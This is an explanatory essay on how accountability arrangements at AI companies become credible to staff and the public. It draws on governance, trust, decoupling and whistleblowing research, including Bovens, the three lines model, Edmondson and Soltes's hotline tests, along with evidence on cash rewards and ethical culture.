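# How Accountability Arrangements for AI Systems Become Credible to Staff and the Public

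## What is an accountability arrangement, and when is it credible?

An accountability arrangement is any set-up under which a company must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have adopted many measures meant to serve this purpose, such as written safety policies, hotlines for worried employees, oversight boards and agreements with outside testers. An arrangement is credible when people believe, on good evidence, that it will work even when this goes against the company's interests, for example by delaying a product or making an embarrassing finding public. Employees and the public may trust an arrangement that fails under pressure or dismiss one that would have worked.

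Most of the concepts for telling these cases apart predate the AI industry and come from public administration, auditing, management research and sociology.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from a study of the European Union, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted to establish whether European officials answered to anyone, but the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he gave it a definition narrow enough to check. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act with little supervision, still starts from this wording.

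Suppose an AI company releases a model after its own tests showed that the model could help an attacker break into computer networks. The actor is the company or, one level down, the executive who approved the release. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as the board or a regulator, so a blog post addressed to the whole world has no forum. The obligation may come from a statute, a contract or the company's own promise, as long as the company cannot simply choose what account to give. The actor explains and justifies the release by producing the test results and the reasons for thinking the safeguards adequate. The forum can question the actor, for example by asking for the raw data or asking why one test ended early. The forum then judges the decision, and the consequences might be a fine, the withdrawal of the model, the executive's dismissal or bad publicity.

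For Bovens, accountability requires only that consequences be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but usually depend on a parliament to press the minister to correct it. Outside evaluators of AI models are often in the same position. They can report a danger, but their work has no effect on the company unless a board, a regulator or a large customer acts on the report. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, since a forum needs information, but publishing information is not enough because it does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it.

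European law now provides a forum with most of these parts. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), commit to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. They have two days to report after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, provides the consequences. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could request information, seek access to models and recall them.

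Some people in the industry prefer a much looser forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts an argument by Hoffman and Beato that developers should not need permission to release their inventions, because customers will refuse to deal with those who perform badly or explain too little. This is weak accountability by Bovens's test, because customers can leave but cannot make the company answer questions, and the people a model harms may never have been customers.

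### The usual pieces, and who is independent of whom

Six pieces recur in the arrangements of AI companies:

- A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- An internal safety committee reviews test results and advises on, or decides, whether a model is ready for release.
- A reporting channel is a formal route, such as a hotline or a named officer, for raising a concern outside the ordinary chain of command.
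- The board of directors oversees the executives and can usually replace them.
- An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the company that examines its models or safety practices, in a few cases from inside the company's offices.
- A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information and penalise misconduct.

A company can have several of these and still have nobody inside it who is free to contradict the chief executive. The three lines model, which banks and most listed companies use, makes that gap visible by sorting roles by their distance from management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, maintains the model. The first line is the teams that make and deliver the product and are responsible for the risks they create. In an AI company, these are the researchers who train a model and the staff who release it. The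 second line is the specialists in risk, compliance and security who advise the operating teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether this risk management works and reports to the board. To protect internal audit from the executives, the board hires and fires its head, meets that person in private and approves the unit's work plan.

The boundary between the second and third lines matters most for credibility. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice forms part of management's decisions. A safety committee whose members answer to the chief executive therefore sits in the second line, however able and sincere they are. The IIA reissued the model in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026)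 reports that the new statement keeps the three lines and expands the guidance on independence and coordination. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the statement also reaffirms that a head of audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards against auditing their own work.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should build the third line, an internal audit unit. Such a unit could find ineffective risk practices, correct the board's overly optimistic view and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These associations may not be causal, and they come largely from companies whose auditors know what sound accounts look like. There is no equally settled standard for a safe AI model. Schuett warns that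 senior managers can capture an audit unit, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise ineffective practices.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether people trust an accountability arrangement is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill complained in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture to auditors, that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily measure trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. People can misjudge it in either direction. Professional investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children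 to measles.

Outsiders who cannot watch an institution at work rely on indirect evidence such as audits and inspection reports. O'Neill says that systems of accountability should create incentives to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. A system may do one and fail at the other. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the doctor from liability but which many patients cannot understand. A long technical report on an AI model's dangers could fail in the same way if it were useful to a regulator's engineers and almost nobody else. O'Neill also points out that polls recorded declining trust over the same two or three decades in which accountability requirements grew. This does not show that the requirements caused the decline, and she says few people have investigated the connection, but it gives some reason to doubt that more reporting produces more trust.

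What people look for when they decide whom to trust is the subject of a much-used model in management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. They name three grounds for it:

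- Ability is competence in the particular field. For an AI company it includes the skill to detect a dangerous capability and contain it.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in doing so.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable, and it shows in whether deeds match words.

The grounds vary independently, so a company may employ superb engineers and still break its promises. Predictability does not make up for a missing ground either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable, and that is why nobody risks bringing it.

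Mayer and colleagues also observe that people can cooperate without trust where outside controls would punish deceit. For example, under a strong accountability arrangement, an employee who distrusts her managers may still report a hazard because she expects a regulator to act if they retaliate. She is now trusting the regulator, and the three grounds apply to it too.

### Structures for show

The main reason to doubt a formal arrangement is that it may have little to do with daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They sought to explain why organisations have so many offices, programmes and procedures that barely affect what employees do. They argued that society comes to regard certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation, so adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not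 they work. But these structures often conflict with the practical demands of the job, and strict enforcement would expose the conflict. The organisation therefore keeps the structures but does not make daily work conform to them. It makes its goals vague, leaves decisions to professionals and inspects little. Instead of inspection, it relies on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly.

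Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan insist that people often act in good faith, and that committed staff work hard behind the façade to make things run. They expected decoupling wherever outsiders struggle to judge the output, and they named research and development units, schools and government agencies as examples. AI safety work fits that description well, since outsiders have little to inspect when a disaster does not happen.

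Research on ethics work in technology companies has repeatedly found this pattern. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes unclear mandates and ethical principles that are missing from companies' performance measures. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes official ethics structures that signal to outsiders that a company has adapted, although no one inside is accountable for turning principles into results. It also reports that individual employees sometimes take a symbolic commitment seriously and put it into practice.

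*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) distinguishes two ways a company's policy can fail to achieve its goal. In policy-practice decoupling, staff do not follow the policy. In means-ends decoupling, they follow it faithfully, but it does little for the goal. For example, an AI company might run every test in its safety framework on schedule, using tests that would miss the danger. An auditor who only compares conduct with the written policy will notice if a test was skipped, but not if it was useless. Public pressure for transparency may even shift companies from policy-practice to means-ends decoupling, because outsiders regard breaking a policy as a moral failing.

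### What staff see and what the public sees

Employees and the public judge the same company from different evidence. Employees see who was promoted and who left after raising a concern. They know whether reports to the hotline changed anything and whether the company ever delayed a launch for safety reasons. The public mainly sees the company's statements, incidents that reach the news, and whatever outsiders publish.

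The Code of Practice reflects this divide. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and the absence of retaliation, including through negative evaluations or hostile work environments. Nearly all of this is visible only inside the company. The public receives summaries of the safety framework and model reports where the company must publish them, and the company may first remove sensitive commercial information.

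The three grounds of trust help explain where employees and the public differ. Mayer and colleagues propose that people can judge integrity early, through third parties and observation, but can judge benevolence only through dealings over time. Most of the public will never have the daily dealings with a company that its employees have. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested part of this in a 14-month field study. Employees' trust in top management rose after the introduction of an appraisal system that they found more acceptable, and their views of management's ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the increase. Appraisal is mundane compared with a dangerous AI model, but the result suggests that staff draw conclusions about their leaders from how the company treats them, which a published policy can't show outsiders.

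### How much a signal is worth: an example with invented numbers

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an outsider should learn from a company's gestures. All figures in this example are invented. A company counts as sound if its safety arrangements would hold under pressure, and the outsider starts by assuming a 50% chance that a given company is sound.

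Suppose that 90% of sound companies publish a safety policy, and that 80% of unsound ones do too. Of 100 sound and 100 unsound companies, 170 then publish a policy, and 90 of those are sound. Seeing a policy therefore raises the probability that a company is sound from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose that 60% of sound companies let an outsider publish findings that the company cannot veto, and only 10% of unsound ones do. Of the same 200 companies, 70 take this step and 60 of those are sound, so seeing a company take it raises the probability to about 86%.

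| Step | Sound companies taking it | Unsound companies taking it | Chance of soundness if the company takes it | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety policy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Lets an outsider publish without a veto | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The last column helps explain why nearly everyone publishes a policy: having one hardly helps a company, but lacking one looks bad. The results also depend on the starting point. An employee who has watched a colleague suffer for speaking up might start at 20%. The policy would raise that to 22%, and the outsider's freedom to publish would raise it to 60%.

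A signal is informative when sending it would hurt an unsound company much more than a sound one. Open inspection is informative because only an unsound company has much to fear from the findings. A lavish safety report is not informative just because it is expensive, since it costs both companies about the same. Meyer and Rowan similarly argue that decoupled organisations try to minimise inspection because it would expose the gap between structure and work.

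Such a signal is useful only while it is hard to fake. If unsound companies learn to choose a friendly evaluator or keep problematic systems out of its reach, more of them will invite an evaluator in. If half of the unsound companies did so and the other figures stayed the same, an outsider's freedom to publish would raise the probability that a company is sound to only 55%, barely more than the policy does.

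## Why do employees who see a problem stay silent, and what gets them to report it?

A board, an auditor or a regulator can act only on problems it knows about, and the staff who do the work usually notice a danger before anyone else. How much an accountability arrangement can achieve therefore depends on whether staff speak up, meaning they tell someone with the power to act. Management researchers have studied this mostly in ordinary workplaces such as banks, restaurants and hospitals. They keep finding that employees stay silent because they believe speaking up is dangerous or will change nothing.

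### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University built a theory of "organizational silence" around these two beliefs in 2000. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 paper, traces the beliefs to managers. Many managers fear criticism, especially from subordinates. They also assume that employees mainly look after themselves, that senior management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for feedback, and they attribute what they do get to self-interest or ignorance. Employees talk to each other and conclude that nobody wants to hear from them. They may exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they were unrelated. Managers hear no objections and may assume that employees agree.

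In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, who were also studying for a business degree in the evenings, about why they stayed silent at work. Of these, 34 recalled a time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and a fifth of the interviewees mentioned ethics or fairness. Most gave more than one reason for keeping quiet.

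| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |

The fear at the top of the table is social, and Milliken and colleagues suggest why it matters so much. Someone with a reputation as a troublemaker loses credibility, then invitations to important discussions, then the cooperation of colleagues. Eventually the person can't do the job well, and their career suffers even though nobody decided to punish them. A rule against retaliation does little about this, because there may be no single act to complain about. The interviewees had often learned of the danger from what happened to others, and 26 of the 34 thought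 their colleagues were keeping quiet about the same issue.

Surveys that asked employees why they stayed silent found futility somewhat more common than fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld ideas or information about problems because speaking up seemed pointless, and 20% because they feared the consequences. In a large multinational corporation, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Both results come from a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015). The questions covered everyday problems and suggestions, where the stakes are low and futility is more likely to outweigh fear. But Detert, Burris and Harrison, who study employee silence, stress that the roughly 20% who kept quiet out of fear did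 so about ordinary problems and improvements, so fear is not confined to scandals.

Whether fear or futility is the more common reason for silence also depends on how broadly one defines fear. In the interviews, employees cited futility more often than retaliation but less often than the fear of a bad label. Fear is the more common reason if it includes labels, broken relationships and retaliation, but it may not be if it includes only retaliation.

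A later meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, gives a more useful answer. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) treats speaking up and deliberately withholding as separate behaviours. A person must do one or the other on a single issue, but over a year can raise many problems and withhold several more. In the pooled data, the two behaviours had only a weak negative correlation (−0.15). The study also compared how well two beliefs predicted each behaviour. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up will change something, the opposite of futility. Psychological safety is the belief that one can raise a problem, ask a question or admit a mistake without being humiliated or punished for it.

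Fear better explains why employees withhold concerns, while the belief that speaking up is futile better explains why they do it so little. In Psych Safety's summary for practitioners, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, perceived impact accounts for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up and psychological safety for 28%. For withholding, the figures are 11% and 85%. Sherf and colleagues found the pattern again when they followed employees for six months, and earlier beliefs predicted later behaviour rather than the reverse. *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split in 168 samples covering 63,134 employees, with autonomy among the factors that mattered more for speaking up and psychological safety among those that mattered more for silence.

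Companies therefore need both to protect employees who raise concerns and to act on those concerns. Anonymous channels and a ban on retaliation may persuade an engineer to stop hiding a worrying test result, but she is more likely to volunteer her next doubt if she saw somebody act on the last one. Protection alone may reduce how much employees hide without producing many more warnings.

Low rank can keep employees silent. Almost a third of the people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned their own inexperience or junior position. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports on three further studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of health care workers, in which feeling powerless was a key reason people stayed silent. An employee's immediate boss can partly offset this. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* describes a 2007 paper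 in which James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 crew members at a restaurant chain and then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Staff spoke up more under managers they considered open to ideas, largely because they felt safer, and the manager's behaviour mattered most for the best performers.

Staying silent also seems to harm employees. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found that people who stayed silent more and spoke up less reported more burnout, with a correlation of 0.36. The studies mostly measured emotional exhaustion, which may itself keep people from speaking up.

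### Why a low count of reports can be a bad sign

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a study of drug errors in two teaching hospitals. Her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reports that the better the staff rated their nurse manager, the more errors their unit had on record. She had expected nursing units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors.

Medical investigators collected data on errors in eight hospital units over six months by reading charts and visiting the wards every day and by inviting confidential reports. Recorded rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, units whose nurse managers coached staff better tended to have higher recorded error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson suspected that these units were hiding fewer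 mistakes rather than making more. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, spent time in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the order of the error rates, except that one unit was out of place.

The most telling evidence comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone volunteered the information, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. This pattern would fit if good leadership changes what people admit more than what they do. However, the estimates are rough because there were only eight units, and Edmondson conceded that she could not separate the errors people made from those they found. The idea that the open units were also safer remained a conjecture.

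Counting error reports can make a more dangerous unit look safer. In a hypothetical example, one unit makes 20 errors in a year and its staff report 80% of them, or 16, while another makes 30 errors and its staff report 20%, or six. A manager who favors the unit with fewer reports will praise the more dangerous one, and if a bonus depends on the ranking, staff in the safer unit will learn to report less.

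Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* contrasts the most punitive hospital units with the most open. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes, and staff trusted colleagues not to make them feel worse. Edmondson later made "psychological safety" the standard term for this, though her 1996 paper does not use it. She found that it differed sharply between wards of the same hospital, which makes it a property of small groups rather than whole organisations. A company-wide survey average can therefore hide a team in which nobody dares to speak. She also warned that an insincere invitation to speak can silence people more effectively than open authoritarianism.

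Many executives still wrongly treat a low number of reports as a good sign. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems and so has an interest in their use, researchers describe leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports at all. The researchers point out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the system exists.

### Do company hotlines work when someone uses them?

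The most common formal remedy for silence is a hotline. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously. Prosecutors and judges may also treat a company more leniently if it has a working hotline. These incentives reward companies for having a hotline, but until recently hardly anyone had checked whether the hotlines worked.

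In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested companies' reporting channels by using them. He sent each of nearly 250 companies four enquiries about possible misconduct, covering manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. He drew the companies at random from two indices of large and medium-sized American firms. Compliance officers helped him make the messages as vague and untidy as real ones. He phrased each as a request for guidance about something that might be about to happen, so that a functioning office would have to answer. He sent them at staggered times through web forms or by email, then waited two weeks for replies. He tested telephone lines and web links separately. An earlier version of the paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method in detail.

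A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. Some phone numbers were dead, some emails bounced, and some links led to an error message or the company's home page. One "anonymous" email hotline accepted messages only from the company's own email accounts, which identify the sender. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told the caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. Soltes also read the codes of conduct and found that 13% of all companies in the sample explicitly discouraged anonymity. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to discourage it.

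About 90% of the companies with working lines answered in time, and Soltes concluded that the common criticism of hotlines, that companies ignore what comes in, is overstated. The quality of the answers varied more. The bribery enquiry was about a city council member who had asked to use the company's car park for his child's school, when the council might later rule on the company's building plans. Most companies asked for more details. Of the 46 that gave a direct answer, about half said to go ahead and about half said no, some citing their anti-bribery policy.

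Soltes's sample left out small companies, where hotlines are probably worse. He also could not see whether companies investigated reports properly, and a company with an excellent hotline can still have a broken investigation process. He cites an audit manager at ADT, a seller of security systems, who wrote that his company had received more than seven hotline calls about one scheme over two years and had not investigated. The scheme cost the company over $100,000. A proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers took no action after numerous hotline reports that staff were opening fraudulent customer accounts.

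Soltes mentions in passing that, because of privacy and the risk of litigation, companies typically don't tell the person who made a report what came of it, even when they dismiss the offender. This may do more damage than a dead telephone line, because that person has no evidence that the report mattered and may tell colleagues so. A company can act on every report and still leave its staff convinced that reporting is futile. It could counter this without naming anyone by telling staff how many reports it received, how many it upheld and what changed as a result.

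### More reports, fewer lawsuits

A high number of reports might be a sign of a healthy company, just as a low number can be a sign of fear, and a much larger dataset offers some evidence for this. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs the companies' reporting systems. More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required companies to set up reporting channels.

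Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less when they did. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of the research. Companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more than others had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the following three years. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, as did companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings.

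Companies with many reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports does not merely track the amount of misconduct. But this correlation does not show that an extra report prevents a lawsuit. Good management could explain both, since a decent, well-run company may have a hotline that staff trust and also give people few reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch controlled for related company characteristics, but no database records how managers treat bad news. A company that only ran a poster campaign for its hotline could not count on paying a fifth less in settlements. It could learn more by promoting the hotline at randomly chosen sites first and comparing them with the rest.

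The outcome they measured also limits how far the result generalizes. Lawsuits over harassment or discrimination are frequent enough to count, but a disaster that has never happened offers no past cases, so these data provide little evidence about whether internal reports would prevent one.

A reporting channel may even do harm if reports have no real consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper calls the usual case in practice. It warns that a reporting system can make a company appear compliant when misconduct is widespread. The hotline is then a façade, an example of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

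### What does legal protection add?

Employees play a large part in exposing wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors, analysts or the media did. According to Association of Certified Fraud Examiners figures cited by Soltes, tips uncovered nearly 40% of cases. Those frauds had lasted a median of 17 months, against 24 months for those that external auditors found. Both sets of figures cover only detected frauds.

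The employees who exposed these frauds often said they suffered for it. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee by name, the employee alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities. These are allegations, and people who suffered may be more likely to go public. But colleagues see the same events, and their impressions add to the fear that Morrison and Milliken described.

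Sarbanes-Oxley was supposed to encourage reporting by forbidding listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or the government. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined the first three years of retaliation claims in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage, before the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, and 6.5% of appeals to an administrative judge. Moberly attributed these low rates partly to officials who read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it, to the employees' disadvantage. Some of the losing claims were also no doubt weak, and companies may settle the strongest before a ruling.

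The US Supreme Court has since made one whistleblower protection easier to use and limited another. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), it ruled that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not show that the employer intended to retaliate, which had been one of the harder things to prove. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), it ruled that the stronger remedies of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010, protect only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who has raised a concern only inside the company must therefore rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives a cautious employee a reason to go straight to the SEC.

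The European Union has instead tried to strengthen internal reporting channels. A 2019 directive requires public and private bodies with 50 or more staff to set up internal channels and policies to protect those who use them, according to U4, an anti-corruption resource centre. The dead telephone lines that Soltes found suggest that this requirement achieves little unless somebody tests whether the channels work.

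Even when a law is well enforced, it can take years of litigation to compensate an employee, but she decides whether to speak based on what she expects beforehand. The law also does nothing about the belief that speaking up is futile, which Sherf and colleagues found mainly determines how much people speak up.

### Do cash rewards help?

Money could compensate employees for retaliation, and two American programmes offer large sums. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

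Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Fraud in health care often means overcharging the government, so whistleblowers can earn rewards under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards, so the gap may overstate their effect. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, offers stronger evidence of cause and effect because it uses differences in whistleblowers' financial incentives between federal court circuits. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also spent longer investigating the lawsuits and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Those shares should have fallen if money mainly attracted opportunists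 with weak cases.

Companies have long objected that rewards tempt employees to take problems to the regulator that a manager might have fixed. The SEC usually responds by citing its 2018 report to Congress, which found that about 83% of award recipients who had worked for the company concerned had first raised the matter internally or understood that their superiors already knew. This figure covers only insiders who won an award, a small and unusually successful group, though Soltes cites it as if it covered everyone who reported to the SEC. It shows that most of these insiders did not bypass their employers and were not satisfied with their employers' response, but it can't show how many other employees would have told a manager if there had been no reward.

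The evidence from internal reports is mixed on that point. Stubben and Welch observed that the share of internal reports about accounting fell after Dodd-Frank introduced rewards for reporting outside the company, as the objection would predict. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of reports increased, and accounting reports were already rare. In an earlier draft, they found no link between how actively a company's staff used the internal system and how many reports went to regulators. The SEC's rules also reduce the conflict between internal reporting and outside rewards. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her as having reported to it on the date of her internal report. It can also increase the award for someone who used the company's internal system.

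Both programmes pay only when someone has broken the law and the government has recovered money. They suit fraud, where the harm can be measured in money and a court can establish it afterwards. An engineer who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous to release cannot claim a reward. She may also have no protection from retaliation if the law covers only reports of illegal conduct, a gap that legislators have begun to address for AI companies' staff. Whether she speaks up will depend mostly on whether she expects her superiors to listen and on what she has seen happen to the last person who raised a doubt.

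## Do leaders and culture matter more than reporting lines and compliance programmes?

Employees speak up more when they expect their superiors to listen, so a company might gain more by working on its leaders than on its hotline. Many researchers in business ethics take this view, and American law has moved towards it. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission issued guidelines that offered lighter penalties to convicted companies that had a compliance programme, meaning written rules, training, monitoring and discipline to keep staff within the law and company policy. Most large companies then set one up. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi recount in *Regulating for ethical culture* (2017) that many of these programmes followed the letter of the guidelines but had little to do with daily work. In 2004 the commission added a duty to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct, but companies still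 had to work out how to create such a culture and tell whether they had one.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied industrial disasters for decades, argues that a company's culture follows from who reports to whom, what managers measure and whom they reward. If he is right, a company that wants a better culture should start by changing how it is organised.

### What employees think the programme is for

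*Managing ethics and legal compliance* (Treviño, Weaver and colleagues, 1999) reports the best-known evidence for putting culture first, a survey of employees at six large American companies. The 2017 review gives the sample as more than 10,000 randomly selected employees at all levels, but a trade report from the time, Workforce's *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999), gives it as more than 2,800. Both figures could be right if the researchers sent out 10,000 questionnaires and got 2,800 back, which would mean that most employees did not answer. Workforce credits the survey to Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed three years later, after the Enron fraud.

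The researchers measured seven outcomes. They asked employees how often in the past year they had seen each of several kinds of misconduct, such as lying to customers or falsifying financial reports. They also asked whether people in the company noticed ethical problems, sought advice about them, brought bad news to managers and reported violations. The last two outcomes were whether the programme improved decisions and how committed employees felt to the company. Employees then picked from a list the goals they believed their company's programme served. From these answers, the researchers measured how far employees saw the programme as an expression of shared values, a way to catch and punish violations, a way to keep good relations with customers and the community, or a shield for top management.

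Programmes that employees saw as based on values did best on all seven outcomes. Those aimed at catching violations or pleasing outsiders also helped, but less. Where employees thought the programme protected top management from blame, they saw more misconduct, noticed fewer ethical issues and were less likely to seek advice. A programme meant to protect management can have the same code, training and hotline as a sincere one, so an inspector who only checks that these exist would not notice the difference.

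The company's general culture had an even larger effect than the programme's orientation, according to *Modeling the Message* (2012), a review of the research by Scott Killingsworth, a practising lawyer. The survey covered nine features of culture, including leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees and open discussion of ethical issues, and each was associated with better results on all seven outcomes. Fair treatment, which included rewards, punishments and supervisors' courtesy, was most strongly linked to employees' commitment to the company and their willingness to bring bad news to managers. That makes sense, because an employee who thinks promotions were rigged has little reason to believe that the company will handle her report fairly.

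In a later study, *Organizational justice and ethics program "follow-through"* (2001), employees who thought their company was fair in general and acted on its own ethics policies saw less unethical behaviour and were more willing to report problems. The effect of acting on those policies also depended on how fair employees thought the company was.

Rules still have some use. *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (Weaver and Treviño, 1999) found that in one large financial services company, a perceived values orientation was associated with seven good outcomes and a perceived compliance orientation with four. The two together were linked to employees' willingness to report misconduct. The 2017 review accordingly recommends a programme based mainly on values but backed by discipline for people who break the rules. Killingsworth also cites a survey by KPMG, an accounting firm that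 sells compliance advice. Companies whose programmes met all nine of KPMG's requirements scored more than twice as high as the rest on employees' belief that the company would protect a whistleblower. But the rest included companies that met eight requirements as well as companies that met none, and a well-run company may be more likely to have a full programme.

### Values on the website and values in the office

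In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) examined whether the values companies advertise are related to their performance and to the values their staff hold. According to the 2013 working-paper version, they read the websites of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that 85% had a section on corporate values. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites and integrity on 70%. Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than others, the stock market did not value them more highly, and they faced class-action lawsuits about as often. Their customers were more satisfied, but perhaps only because such statements are aimed at customers. In an early draft, the researchers reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, shared.

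The researchers then used surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies, conducted by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. They measured integrity by how strongly employees agreed with two statements, that managers do what they say and that they run the business honestly and ethically. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and 0.09 in profitability. These differences are modest, but advertised integrity showed no link with either measure.

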